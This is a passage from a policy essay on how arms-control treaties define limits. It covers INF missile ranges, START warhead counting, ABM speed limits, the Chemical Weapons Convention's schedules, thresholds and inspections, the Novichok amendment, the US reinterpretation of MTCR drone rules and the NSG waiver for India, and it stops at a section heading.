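The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km. Speier's essay explains that the treaty judged a ballistic missile by the range to which its owner had tested it, and a cruise missile by how far it could fly in its standard design mode. In 2012 Russia flew a new ballistic missile, the RS-26, about 5,800 km, reportedly with a light payload. That flight made it an intercontinental missile, which the treaty allowed, although several later tests covered only about 2,000 km. Russia had exceeded the treaty's upper range limit by trading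 payload for range, the same trade that the MTCR guards against when states use it to stay under a limit.

The dispute that ended the treaty was also about tests. The treaty let a party use a fixed launcher on land to test a cruise missile beyond 500 km if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. In 2018 the American government said that Russia had done this with the 9M729, and had then used a mobile launcher to fire the same missile less than 500 km. Each flight looked permissible on its own. Russia denied the charge and gave the missile's maximum range as 480 km. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

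### Attributed warheads and real ones

The START I treaty, signed in 1991 and in force from December 1994 to December 2009, limited warheads as well as launchers. Each side could have 6,000 warheads, but the treaty counted most of them by attribution. The parties agreed on a number of warheads for each type of missile, and every deployed missile of that type counted as carrying that number. Inspectors could check that a missile carried no more. New START, which entered into force in February 2011, instead counted the warheads actually on deployed missiles, but kept an attribution rule for bombers.

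| Weapon | Count under START I | Count under New START | Most it could carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III missile | 3 | Warheads on board | 3 |
| SS-18 missile | 10 | Warheads on board | 10 |
| American bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles | 10 each for the first 150 | 1 | 20 |
| Soviet or Russian bomber with the same | 8 each for the first 180 | 1 | 16 |
| Heavy bomber with only nuclear bombs or short-range missiles | 1 | 1 | A dozen or more |

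The START I negotiators chose to undercount the weapons carried by bombers. A bomber takes hours to reach its target, so it is a poor weapon for a surprise attack, and the discount gave both sides a reason to prefer bombers to missiles. The treaty's total was therefore weighted by danger and was lower than the actual number of weapons.

START I's rules increasingly overcounted the warheads on missiles. In July 2009 the United States had about 5,900 warheads under those rules, but at the end of that year it had fewer than 2,000 operationally deployed. It had removed warheads from many missiles without changing the number the treaty attributed to each one. Retired launchers also still counted until the United States destroyed or converted them under the treaty's procedures. The overcount had some value because a state can put removed warheads back, and START I in effect counted the spaces available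 for them.

New START's count was more accurate for missiles and less accurate for bombers. It allowed 1,550 deployed warheads and counted each bomber as one. Forty bombers able to carry 20 cruise missiles each would have added 40 to the total, although they could deliver 800 weapons. The negotiators had no easy alternative. Neither side normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers, so a count of the weapons on board would have been zero.

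Counting actual warheads also made New START depend on inspectors. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, gave 1,549 warheads, one below the limit, but by then American inspectors had not counted the warheads on a Russian missile for more than two years. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. Attributing a fixed number of warheads to each missile would have made the total easier to verify without inspections, since satellites can still count silos and submarines. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, after the one extension its text allowed.

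### Speed limits for missile defence

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against strategic missiles, the long-range missiles that the superpowers aimed at each other. It did not limit defences against shorter-range missiles, but it barred both sides from giving such defences the ability to counter strategic missiles or testing them for that role. The treaty did not define the line between strategic and shorter-range missiles. This became a practical problem after the Gulf War, when the United States wanted better defences against missiles like the Scud.

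In September 1997 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed two agreed statements. Both allowed interceptors for theatre defence to be tested only against missiles with a speed of no more than 5 km/s and a range of no more than 3,500 km. The two limits are consistent, because a ballistic missile needs a speed of roughly 5 km/s to travel 3,500 km. An intercontinental missile reaches about 7 km/s.

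The first statement covered interceptors with speeds of up to 3 km/s. Those that met the limits on targets complied with the ABM Treaty without further debate. The second covered faster interceptors, for which the parties could not agree on an upper speed. These had to meet the same limits on targets and could not be based in space, but each government would judge for itself whether its system complied.

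The 3 km/s line settled the status of slower systems such as the American army's THAAD. But speed was only a proxy for an interceptor's performance, which also depends on sensors. With early warning from satellites and distant radars, a slow interceptor might defend a small area against a strategic warhead, yet the statements would have classified it as a theatre system. A fast interceptor with poor sensors might be useless against such a warhead and still fall into the disputed class.

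Russia ratified the statements in 2000, but the American president never sent them to the Senate, and they lapsed when the United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002. A later test showed that a limit on test targets can miss an interceptor's ability to destroy longer-range missiles. In November 2020 the American navy used an SM-3 Block IIA, an interceptor developed against medium- and intermediate-range missiles, to destroy a target built to resemble an intercontinental missile. The interceptor's reported speed is about 4.5 km/s, so the second of the 1997 statements would have covered it. Before the 2020 test, its test record would have been that of a theatre defence.

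## Combining lists, quantities and purpose: the Chemical Weapons Convention

The MTCR's partners started with numerical limits and added a purpose criterion six years later, whereas the CWC's drafters based their ban on purpose from the start. They used lists and tonnages only to decide what governments must report and where inspectors may go. People often confuse the lists with the ban. For example, NACWC, India's national authority for the convention, describes Schedule 1 chemicals as "i.e. Chemical Weapons" in a set of questions and answers. But the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, which contains the lists, states that the Schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

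### A ban based on purpose

Article II of the Convention, as published on the OPCW's website, defines a toxic chemical as one that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals through its chemical action on life processes. Many industrial chemicals meet this definition. Such a chemical does not count as a weapon when it is intended for peaceful purposes such as industry, farming, research and medicine; for protection against chemical weapons; for military uses that do not depend on toxicity; or for law enforcement, including riot control.

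The types and quantities of chemicals must also fit the purpose, which inspectors can check even though they cannot directly observe a government's intentions. For example, testing gas masks requires very little nerve agent, so a stock of several tonnes does not meet this requirement even if the government says it is for mask testing.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a similar test. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site summarises the treaty as a ban on agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The treaty has no lists of agents and no inspectorate, so other governments have very little to check a state's claims against. The Soviet Union joined it and ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years afterwards.

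Chlorine shows how the CWC's ban works for a chemical that is not on any Schedule. The German army released it at Ypres in 1915, and industry now makes tens of millions of tonnes a year for uses such as plastics and water treatment. It also falls outside the convention's rules for unlisted organic chemicals, because it contains no carbon. Syria therefore did not have to declare its commercial chlorine or the plants that made it when it joined the convention in 2013.

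In January 2023 the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine on Douma, near Damascus, on 7 April 2018. The team identified 43 people killed by the gas. It had already attributed chlorine attacks at Ltamenah in 2017 and Saraqib in 2018 to the Syrian air force. The Syrian government of the time denied using chemical weapons, and Russia supported it. The Convention's Schedules do not list chlorine, but it counts as a chemical weapon when someone intends to kill people with it.

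Listing chlorine would probably not have helped, because a threshold in tonnes would have covered waterworks and plastics factories worldwide but missed a few cylinders carried by helicopter.

Tear gas is a milder example. Police may use it against rioters, but the convention bans its use as a method of warfare. The OPCW (2025) reports that it visited Ukraine after an incident near the front line in September 2024. Ukraine handed over a grenade shell and soil from a trench, and two laboratories found the tear gas CS in both. States may legally hold riot control agents, and 137 had declared that they did by the end of that year. Chemical analysis cannot distinguish CS used by police from CS used by soldiers, so the case depended on where the samples came from.

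A purpose criterion is also slow to apply. Nearly five years passed between the attack on Douma and the team's report. In 2024 OPCW investigators reported that they did not have enough information to determine whether anyone had used toxic chemicals as a weapon in any of three other alleged chemical attacks in Syria, all from 2017.

### How a chemical gets onto a Schedule

The convention's guidelines for the three lists cover much the same considerations, with different answers.

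| Consideration | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | Someone has developed, made, stockpiled or used it as a weapon | Not among the guidelines | Someone has made, stockpiled or used it as a weapon |
| Toxicity and other properties | Would enable its use as a weapon | Could enable it | Might enable it |
| Closeness to a finished agent | Usable in the final single stage of making a Schedule 1 agent, or closely related to one in structure | Usable in a reaction at the final stage, or important in making a Schedule 1 or 2A chemical | Important in making a Schedule 1 or 2B chemical |
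| Peaceful use | Little or none | Not made in large commercial quantities | May be made in large commercial quantities |

A chemical does not have to meet every guideline to be listed. Governments must take the guidelines into account, but the annex does not weight them, so two chemists could reasonably disagree about a borderline case. Chlorine seems to qualify for Schedule 3 based on its history as a weapon and its commercial use, but the drafters left it out.

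Toxicity alone does not determine which Schedule, if any, a chemical is on. Phosgene and hydrogen cyanide can kill quickly, yet they are on Schedule 3 because industry uses them in bulk. Schedule 3 also lists triethanolamine, an ingredient in cosmetics, as a precursor, meaning a chemical from which someone could make a weapon. Botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, is not on any Schedule.

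The lists make more sense as a way to allocate restrictions and inspections than as a ranking of poisons. If the drafters had sorted chemicals by toxicity and put phosgene on Schedule 1, no country could have held more than a tonne of it, and much of the plastics industry would have had to close. If they had listed only finished agents, a state could have stockpiled everything needed for the last step of production.

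How widely a chemical is used for peaceful purposes is a reasonable guide to how much control an industry can bear, but a poorer guide to how dangerous the chemical is. Rules based on peaceful use are lightest for the chemicals that a secret weapons programme could most easily buy.

The Convention also covers production of chemicals missing from its Schedules. Under Article II, a chemical weapons production facility includes equipment built or used since 1946 to make any unlisted chemical that could serve as a weapon and has no permitted use above 1 tonne a year in the country concerned. A factory for a secret nerve agent meets that definition even if no Schedule lists the agent. The Novichok agents, for example, were not listed until 2019. By the end of 2023, 14 states had declared 97 production facilities of all kinds, and the OPCW had certified 74 as destroyed and 23 as converted to permitted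 uses.

### Declaration and inspection thresholds

Most of the rules for industry set two thresholds. A government must report any site above the declaration threshold to the OPCW, and inspectors may make routine visits to sites above the inspection threshold, which is usually higher. The quantities below are yearly amounts from the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the verification annex. The notice periods and time limits are from the UK government's guide for companies.

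| Chemicals | What counts | Declaration threshold | Inspection threshold | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Production | Any amount, except at some laboratories making under 100 g | Any declared facility | 24 hours | No limit |
| Schedule 2A, starred | Production, processing or use | 1 kg | 10 kg | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 2A, others | Production, processing or use | 100 kg | 1 t | 48 hours | 96 hours |
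| Schedule 2B | Production, processing or use | 1 t | 10 t | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Production | 30 t | 200 t | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Production | 200 t in total | 200 t in total | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Unlisted organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Production | 30 t of one chemical in one plant | 200 t of one chemical in one plant | 120 hours | 24 hours |

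BZ, an incapacitating agent, is the only starred chemical on Schedule 2A. The rules for unlisted chemicals exempt sites that make only explosives or only hydrocarbons, the compounds of hydrogen and carbon found in oil and gas.

Schedule 1 has a ceiling as well. A state may hold no more than 1 tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals together at any time, and may acquire no more than 1 tonne in any year. It may use them only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection. The copy of the annex on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site also gives the limits on where a state may make them:

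- at one "single small-scale facility", where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, all the vessels above 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres together, and the production lines must not be set up to run continuously;
- at one other facility making up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes;
- at other approved facilities making up to 10 kg a year each for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals;
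- at laboratories making less than 100 g a year each for the same three purposes, which need not be declared.

The limits on vessels are capability criteria that support an input criterion, the one-tonne limit. Inspectors cannot see what a facility made before they arrived, but they can measure its vessels. With small vessels and no continuous production, a state would need many batches to exceed a tonne, and each batch would increase the risk of discovery.

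For Schedule 2 chemicals, the annex counts processing and use as well as production, and a site qualifies if its figure for any of the past three years, or its forecast for the next, is above the threshold. For Schedule 3 chemicals, it counts only production, either in the past year or forecast for the next. A factory could buy 5,000 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical and turn it into something else without becoming a declared Schedule 3 site.

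For Schedule 2 chemicals, the declaration thresholds are a tenth of the inspection thresholds (UK government, 2025), which gives the OPCW some warning. A site whose use of a Schedule 2B chemical rises from 2 tonnes to 9 tonnes has to report the actual amount each year, so officials can see it approaching the 10-tonne inspection threshold.

The warning is much weaker for Schedule 3 because governments report production in ranges, the lowest of which is 30 to 200 tonnes. A site that makes 199 tonnes is therefore reported the same way as one that makes 31. For most unlisted organic chemicals, the declaration and inspection thresholds are both 200 tonnes, so a site just below them is not declared.

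### Mixtures

A firm may sell a listed chemical in a mixture. The annex exempts weak mixtures in general terms and leaves the details to later guidelines, which must consider how easily someone could recover the chemical. The parties settled on percentage limits. According to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022), a Schedule 2B or Schedule 3 chemical does not count if it makes up 30 per cent or less of a mixture. For Schedule 2A the limit is 1 per cent. A site may also ignore a mixture containing between 1 and 10 per cent of a 2A chemical if the yearly amount of that chemical in it is below the inspection threshold.

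The United States uses a looser rule for Schedule 3 than the OPCW's guidelines. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities Involving Schedule 3 Chemicals*, American firms count the chemical only if it makes up at least 80 per cent of the mixture. A plant that makes 100 tonnes of a mixture containing 60 per cent of a Schedule 3 chemical must declare 60 tonnes of that chemical under the OPCW's guidelines, but not under the American rules.

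Such differences also distort the trade figures. In their reports for 2023, governments declared 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the thresholds, and in 567 of them, or 70 per cent, the reports did not match. According to the OPCW's handbook, the likely causes include different mixture rules, cargoes that leave in December and arrive in January, and confusion over units of weight. Most of the mismatches probably have innocent causes. But trade figures could be one of the better clues to an undeclared buyer of a Schedule 3 chemical, and a diverted cargo would be hard to pick out among 567 discrepancies.

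### An invented plant site

Take a chemical works with five plants. A "plant" in the convention is a fairly self-contained area or building, and a "plant site" is a group of plants under one operational control. In 2026 the works has these activities:

| Plant | Activity | Amount that counts | Declared? | Open to routine inspection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Make 150 t and 60 t of the same Schedule 3 chemical | 210 t | Yes | Yes |
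| C | Makes 28 t of that chemical | None | No | No |
| D | Uses 9.5 t of a Schedule 2B chemical, after using 12 t in 2024 | 12 t | Yes | Yes |
| E | Makes 160 t of ordinary unlisted organic chemicals and 28 t of one containing phosphorus | 188 t | No | No |

The works made 238 tonnes of the Schedule 3 chemical, but plant C's share does not count. The 30-tonne threshold applies to each plant separately, and under the American rules, firms leave out any plant below it when they add up a site's production. If plant B had made 29 tonnes instead of 60, the works would have made 207 tonnes but declared only plant A's 150. That chemical would not then have made the works subject to routine inspection.

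Splitting the output has a larger effect. If the owner moved half of the 210 tonnes to a second site, the owner would declare 105 tonnes at each site, and neither would be open to inspection for it. If the owner instead divided production among eight plants on the original site, each would make about 26 tonnes and the owner would not have to declare any of them. The 210 tonnes might still appear in the national total, but the parties have never agreed on guidelines for compiling that total for Schedule 3 production.

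Plant D's 9.5 tonnes is just under the inspection threshold, but the 12 tonnes from 2024 keep it open to inspection until the end of 2027. If those 12 tonnes came in 20 tonnes of a 60 per cent solution, the firm could instead have bought 40 tonnes of a 30 per cent solution, received the same amount of the chemical and had nothing to declare.

Plant E is 12 tonnes below the 200-tonne threshold. If it made 31 tonnes of the phosphorus compound instead of 28, the works would have to declare the plant, but that amount would still not give inspectors the right to a routine visit.

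A government that wanted the chemical for weapons would probably leave the whole site off its declaration and hope to escape notice, rather than use eight small plants.

### How many sites inspectors visit

The OPCW's figures for the end of 2024 show how many sites pass each threshold.

| Type of site | Declared | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Average wait at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
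| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 years |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years |
| All | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 | 25 years |

Only 26 of the 400 declared Schedule 3 sites are below the inspection threshold. If many firms were limiting their output to avoid inspection, that number would be higher. The figures do not cover firms that stay below 30 tonnes, the threshold for declaration.

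The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019. The number fell to about 80 a year in 2020 and 2021, during the pandemic, and had recovered to 200 by 2024. In March 2026 Britain was still asking for a return to 241, in its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026).

The inspectors made 200 visits in 2024 and recorded no uncertainties about compliance. Eleven visits raised issues that needed further attention, and after 108 visits the inspectors recommended that governments supply more information in their declarations. Three times they arrived at a site and found that it had looked open to inspection only because of a mistake in its declaration. They took samples for analysis on only six visits, and had taken none in 2021 or 2022.

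Some sites may be missing from the lists because their governments have no way of finding them. The OPCW (2024) reports that at the end of July 2023, 113 states had full rules requiring firms to declare plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, and another 16 had partial rules. About a third of the parties had none. Many of those probably have very little chemical industry, but without a reporting rule neither they nor the OPCW can be sure.

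### Whether inspections fall where the risk is

The OPCW inspects each Schedule 1 and 2 site far more often than other sites, in line with the order of danger the lists imply. Yet 137 of the 200 inspections in 2024, and about half of the inspectors' days at industrial sites, went to plants that were subject to inspection only because they made unlisted organic chemicals. Governments have argued for years about whether this is too much.

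India and some other states have wanted inspections to follow a hierarchy of risk, with Schedule 1 chemicals first and unlisted chemicals last. Their argument is partly about fairness, because a country with a large ordinary chemical industry receives many inspections of factories that have never handled chemical weapons or their ingredients. Most of these factories also pose little risk, since a plant that makes one bulk solvent all year, for example, is poorly suited to producing nerve agent.

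Western governments have tended to want more visits to unlisted producers, especially versatile ones. Many of these plants make small batches of different pesticides or drug ingredients and can switch products in days. That flexibility would be more useful to a weapons programme than a large dedicated plant making a Schedule 3 chemical, and a versatile plant's normal output would include no listed chemicals. This is the better argument, because someone planning to cheat has good reason to avoid the sites that inspectors visit most. But it supports inspecting versatile plants, while the convention's threshold selects large ones.

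A batch plant that makes 45 tonnes each of four phosphorus compounds produces 180 tonnes in total, so its government must declare it but it is not subject to routine inspection, while a works that makes 500,000 tonnes of a single solvent is. The separate rule for phosphorus, sulphur and fluorine was a sensible attempt to do better, since the classic nerve agents contain phosphorus and mustard gas contains sulphur. However, it lowers only the declaration threshold, to 30 tonnes, and leaves the inspection threshold at 200.

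The declarations do not make up for this. A Schedule 2 declaration must include each plant's production capacity and whether the plant is dedicated to one activity or multi-purpose. For unlisted organic chemicals, the annex, as reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires only the site's name, owner, address and main activities, the approximate number of plants, and a production range. The British guide warns companies that inspectors arrive knowing little, if anything, about a site's manufacturing processes. The OPCW picks these sites at random, weighted by geography and by the limited information it has about each one. Governments could fix much of this by adding a question about versatility to the form, though that would mean more paperwork for some 4,600 sites and more anxiety about trade secrets.

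Two other rules make inspections follow risk less closely. The first caps visits to a state's Schedule 3 and unlisted-chemical sites at 20 a year, so a state with 1,000 such sites could expect each to be visited at most once every 50 years on average. The cap matters most in countries such as China, where the OPCW reached its 500th industry inspection in 2024, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Under the second rule, once inspectors have visited a site for one kind of declared plant, the selection software treats it as already inspected for any other kinds there. This avoids duplicate visits but lowers the odds of inspection for some of the most varied sites.

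At the 2024 rate, a site that makes unlisted organic chemicals has about a 3 per cent chance of a visit in any year. If sites are selected independently each year, the chance of at least one visit in ten years is 1 − 0.969¹⁰, or about 27 per cent. The owner gets five days' notice, and the inspectors will probably not take samples. Someone misusing a versatile plant for a few weeks would have a good chance of escaping a routine inspection. The visits still give governments a reason to keep accurate records, and they make long-running misuse riskier.

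No one has shown that the best-documented violations of recent years involved declared commercial plants. The Islamic State group fired sulphur mustard at the Syrian town of Marea in 2015, according to the OPCW's investigators. Syria's government amended its first declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research and development sites and work on six chemical warfare agents that it had left out. When the government fell in December 2024, 19 of the 26 issues that the OPCW had raised about the declaration were still unresolved.

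The convention has a separate procedure for undeclared sites, called a challenge inspection. Any party may demand one anywhere on another party's territory, with 12 hours' notice, and inspectors may stay for up to 84 hours. According to the British guide, no party has ever requested one. A government that does must publicly accuse another state, and it will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing.

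## Revising a criterion and making exceptions to it

In 2019 the CWC's parties changed the Schedules for the first time, using a procedure with fixed deadlines, which the other regimes lack. The United States reinterpreted a missile rule after failing to persuade its partners to change it. The main nuclear exporters exempted one country from a rule they kept for others. The NPT's definition of a nuclear-weapon State has never changed.

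### Adding the Novichok agents to the Schedules

The main text of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is hard to amend. Under Article XV, a third of the parties must ask for an amendment conference, a majority of all parties must vote for the change with none voting against, and every government that voted for it must then ratify it. The definition of a chemical weapon in Article II can be changed only through this process.

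The Schedules have a simplified procedure, which also covers administrative and technical changes to most parts of the other annexes:

1. A party sends its proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who circulates it.
2. Within 60 days, the Director-General evaluates how the change would affect the convention.
3. Within 90 days of receiving the proposal, the Executive Council recommends that the parties adopt or reject it.
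4. The parties have 90 days to object. If none does, the recommendation stands.
5. If any party objects, the conference of all the parties decides at its next session. It seeks consensus, but a two-thirds majority of those voting is enough.
6. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies the parties, unless the Council recommends or the conference sets another period.

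The change binds every party, and no parliament has to ratify it. A single objection can delay a change but cannot block it.

The Soviet Union developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War. Western governments knew about them by the 1990s. According to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020), these governments kept quiet during the negotiations because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and advertising a new class of weapon. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist from the Soviet programme, published chemical structures in a 2008 book. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) recounts that the OPCW's scientific advisers considered the subject in 2011, but published accounts disagreed and the advisers could not verify any of them.

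On 4 March 2018 a Novichok nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. That June two people in nearby Amesbury found a perfume bottle containing the agent, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died. Guatemala had already raised the possibility of changing the Schedules, at a Council meeting on 4 April. Two weeks after that meeting, Russia suggested that the Director-General draft a change, although only a party to the Convention can formally propose one.

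Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two large families of Novichoks to Schedule 1 on 16 October 2018. The Director-General's evaluation took 59 days, and the Council recommended adoption on the 90th day, 14 January 2019. Russia dissociated itself from the Council's consensus without opposing the decision, but objected on 9 April, five days before the deadline.

Russia had also submitted its own five-part package. Two parts overlapped with the joint proposal, and a third added one more Novichok. The fourth covered carbamates, an unrelated class of nerve agents that the United States had studied during the Cold War but never made into weapons. The OPCW's staff found that the chemicals in the fifth part did not meet the guidelines for Schedule 1, and the Council declined to recommend the package. Burundi objected to that decision, also on 9 April, so both proposals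 went to the conference.

Russia dropped the fifth part in September. The OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Fourth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2019) records that the conference approved both proposals on 27 November 2019. Kelle adds that it approved them by consensus and with a single stroke of the gavel. The Director-General notified the parties on 10 December, and the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) gives 7 June 2020 as the date of entry into force. That was 27 months after the Salisbury attack and 600 days after the joint proposal. If nobody had objected, the joint proposal could have taken effect in October 2019, so Russia's objection delayed it by about eight months.

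Russia probably settled because it saw that it might lose a vote. It also gained from the settlement, since adding the carbamates put the products of old American research on the same list as those of old Soviet research. The Schedule 1 guidelines also helped, because they gave the staff a technical reason to reject one part of a package from a country that many members were accusing of murder.

The new entries left gaps. Costanzi and Koblentz pointed out that one entry covered a single compound where it should have covered a family, and that another of Mirzayanov's families was missing altogether. In August 2020, less than three months after the change took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a nerve agent that was on none of the Schedules. Its structure combined features of several of the newly added chemicals. Navalny survived, but died in a Russian prison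 in February 2024. In 2026 the UK and four other governments concluded that he had been killed by epibatidine, a toxin that is also unlisted, and the OPCW's head confirmed that the convention covers it.

The convention's ban covered all these substances from the start, so a slow amendment does less harm than it would in a treaty that bans only what it lists. But the delay can still leave a facility undeclared. Russia announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the institute at Shikhany where former Soviet scientists say the Novichoks originated. Costanzi and Koblentz note that if the demolition was finished before June 2020, Russia would not have to declare the site under the new entries. The convention's older duty to declare former weapons facilities still applied, but Russia has always denied working on these agents.

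### The American reading of the drone rules

The MTCR decides by consensus and has no deadlines or fallback vote, so a partner that dislikes a proposal can keep delaying it from one meeting to the next.

The United States tried to relax the Missile Technology Control Regime's rules for the large surveillance drones in Category I. It circulated a paper at the partners' plenary meeting in 2017 and made a detailed proposal in March 2018. Under the proposal, drones with a top speed below 800 km/h, other than cruise missiles, would move to the milder rules of Category II. The speed threshold needed its own measurement rules, as range and payload had. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), the proposal included a definition of a cruise missile and a method for determining a drone's speed, which the annex lacked.

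Christopher Ford, an assistant secretary of state, was the official in charge. Ford (2020), in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, lists five meetings of technical experts, two plenaries and two meetings of another MTCR forum at which the partners discussed the idea. The Americans revised it repeatedly. Ford blamed "foot-dragging by some" for the failure and said that even one "bellicose geopolitical revisionist" could hold up a reform. He named no country, though among the partners the description fits Russia best.

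On 24 July 2020 the United States announced that it would apply the 800 km/h line to its own exports. It presented this as an interpretation of the existing guidelines. Ford argued that people were treating the "strong presumption" against Category I exports as a ban, and that the new policy merely specified when a government could overcome it. American officials would still assess each sale, and the ban on exporting factories for Category I drones remained in place.

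The case for the change was that a slow surveillance drone is a poor substitute for a nuclear missile. Refusing to sell such drones left the market to countries outside the regime, such as China, which ask their customers fewer questions. Ford also argued more broadly that fixed technical parameters can damage even a wise set of rules as technology advances. In talks on norms for cyberspace, Ford's department had therefore tried to define irresponsible behaviour by its effects rather than by the tools used.

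The legal argument is weaker than the practical one. A presumption can be overcome, but under the guidelines this should happen on "rare occasions", and a standing policy for a whole class of drones is hard to describe as rare.

Critics were more worried about what other governments would do. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (Kimball, 2020) reports that Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, said the decision would allow others to ignore international restraints. She also doubted that it would win many sales, because buyers increasingly wanted smaller drones that Category I does not cover. Senator Bob Menendez objected that the weapons would go to governments that abuse human rights.

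The most serious objection for a drafter came from Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official. He warned in a 2018 speech that relaxing the rules for drones could legitimise doing the same for ballistic and cruise missiles with conventional warheads, because armies increasingly use those in ordinary operations as well. There is less evidence of a direct danger from drones. Some experts fear that a buyer could turn one into a cruise missile, but the Congressional Research Service cites two reports by the RAND research organisation that play this down. The Service considers the speed limit's effects on proliferation unclear.

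The Biden administration kept the 2020 policy. On 15 September 2025 the second Trump administration went further and said it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of manned fighter aircraft. The MTCR does not cover manned aircraft, so this approach is far from the treatment that Category I prescribes for large drones. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, cites a Reuters report that the change could allow the sale of more than 100 MQ-9 drones to Saudi Arabia.

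An American official told Reuters that the aim was to stop "ceding that space to Turkey and China". Turkey has belonged to the MTCR since 1997, so membership alone cannot explain America's lost sales. The complaint also suggests that, as Stohl predicted, the 2020 policy had not won back much of the market.

A later American rule, in force since 13 August 2026, mainly concerns smaller commercial drones. Under it, national security controls begin at a flight time of three hours instead of 30 minutes (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter reports in *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls* (2026) that missile technology controls still cover drones with a range of at least 300 km.

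The rule affects MTCR items only below Category I. It adds a missile technology control to the entry for certain military drones, as DLA Piper's *Two US drone actions reshape export controls and import tariffs* (2026) explains. It also widens a licence exception that lets firms send some drones with a 300 km range to close allies without an individual licence. Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs* notes that the exception is available only if the drone cannot carry 500 kg that far. The original threshold therefore remains in American regulations, although the State Department now gives it much less weight when reviewing a sale.

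### The nuclear suppliers' waiver for India

Governments set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's 1974 nuclear test to coordinate their conditions for exporting nuclear material and equipment. From 1992 its guidelines generally required any buyer that was not a nuclear-weapon State to accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities, whereas the NPT requires safeguards only on what the supplier sells. India could not meet the stricter condition without opening its weapons programme to inspectors.

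In July 2005 President George W. Bush promised to seek an exception. The United States brought a draft to the group in August 2008, but two days of talks ended without agreement. New Zealand's disarmament minister, Phil Goff, called the talks "robust and constructive" in Scoop's *US-India civil nuclear agreement* (2008). The peace organisation WILPF says that six governments (Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland) vocally opposed the deal and came under "strong-arm pressure" from Washington. Among other things, they wanted trade to end if India tested again.

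The members met again on 4 September. The next day India's foreign minister restated the country's non-proliferation policy, and on 6 September the group approved a revised text by consensus, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008).

The waiver lets members sell to India's civil nuclear facilities as long as those facilities are under IAEA safeguards. In the text, the Nuclear Suppliers Group bases this on steps that India had taken or promised:

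- separating its civil facilities from its military ones and putting the civil ones under safeguards;
- accepting wider IAEA inspection rights at those civil facilities;
- not passing enrichment or reprocessing technology to states that lack it;
- following the group's export guidelines;
- continuing its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests.

Members must tell each other at their plenary meetings what they have transferred, and any member can call for consultations if it thinks circumstances require them. The waiver makes no direct reference to a future Indian test (Rediff, *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document*, 2008). But it applies "without prejudice to national positions", so a government that wanted to cut off trade after a test could say that it had never agreed to keep trading.

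India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, said the waiver ended the country's "isolation from the nuclear mainstream". The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called it "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". WILPF claimed that it violated the NPT, which is hard to reconcile with the treaty's wording, because the waiver keeps safeguards on everything the suppliers sell. The critics had a stronger case under a 1995 decision by the NPT's parties that new supply contracts should require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities.

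The suppliers' rule still applies to other buyers outside the NPT. Pakistan wanted similar treatment and has not received it. The waiver names one country and sets no test that another could pass, so Pakistan cannot learn from it how to qualify. Naming only one country limited the damage to the rule, because nobody else qualified automatically, but it also showed that a powerful sponsor could matter more than the criterion. A general test for exemptions would have been fairer, but the six governments would have liked it even less because it would have given every nuclear-armed state outside the treaty a standard to work toward.

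### Why nobody amends the NPT's definition

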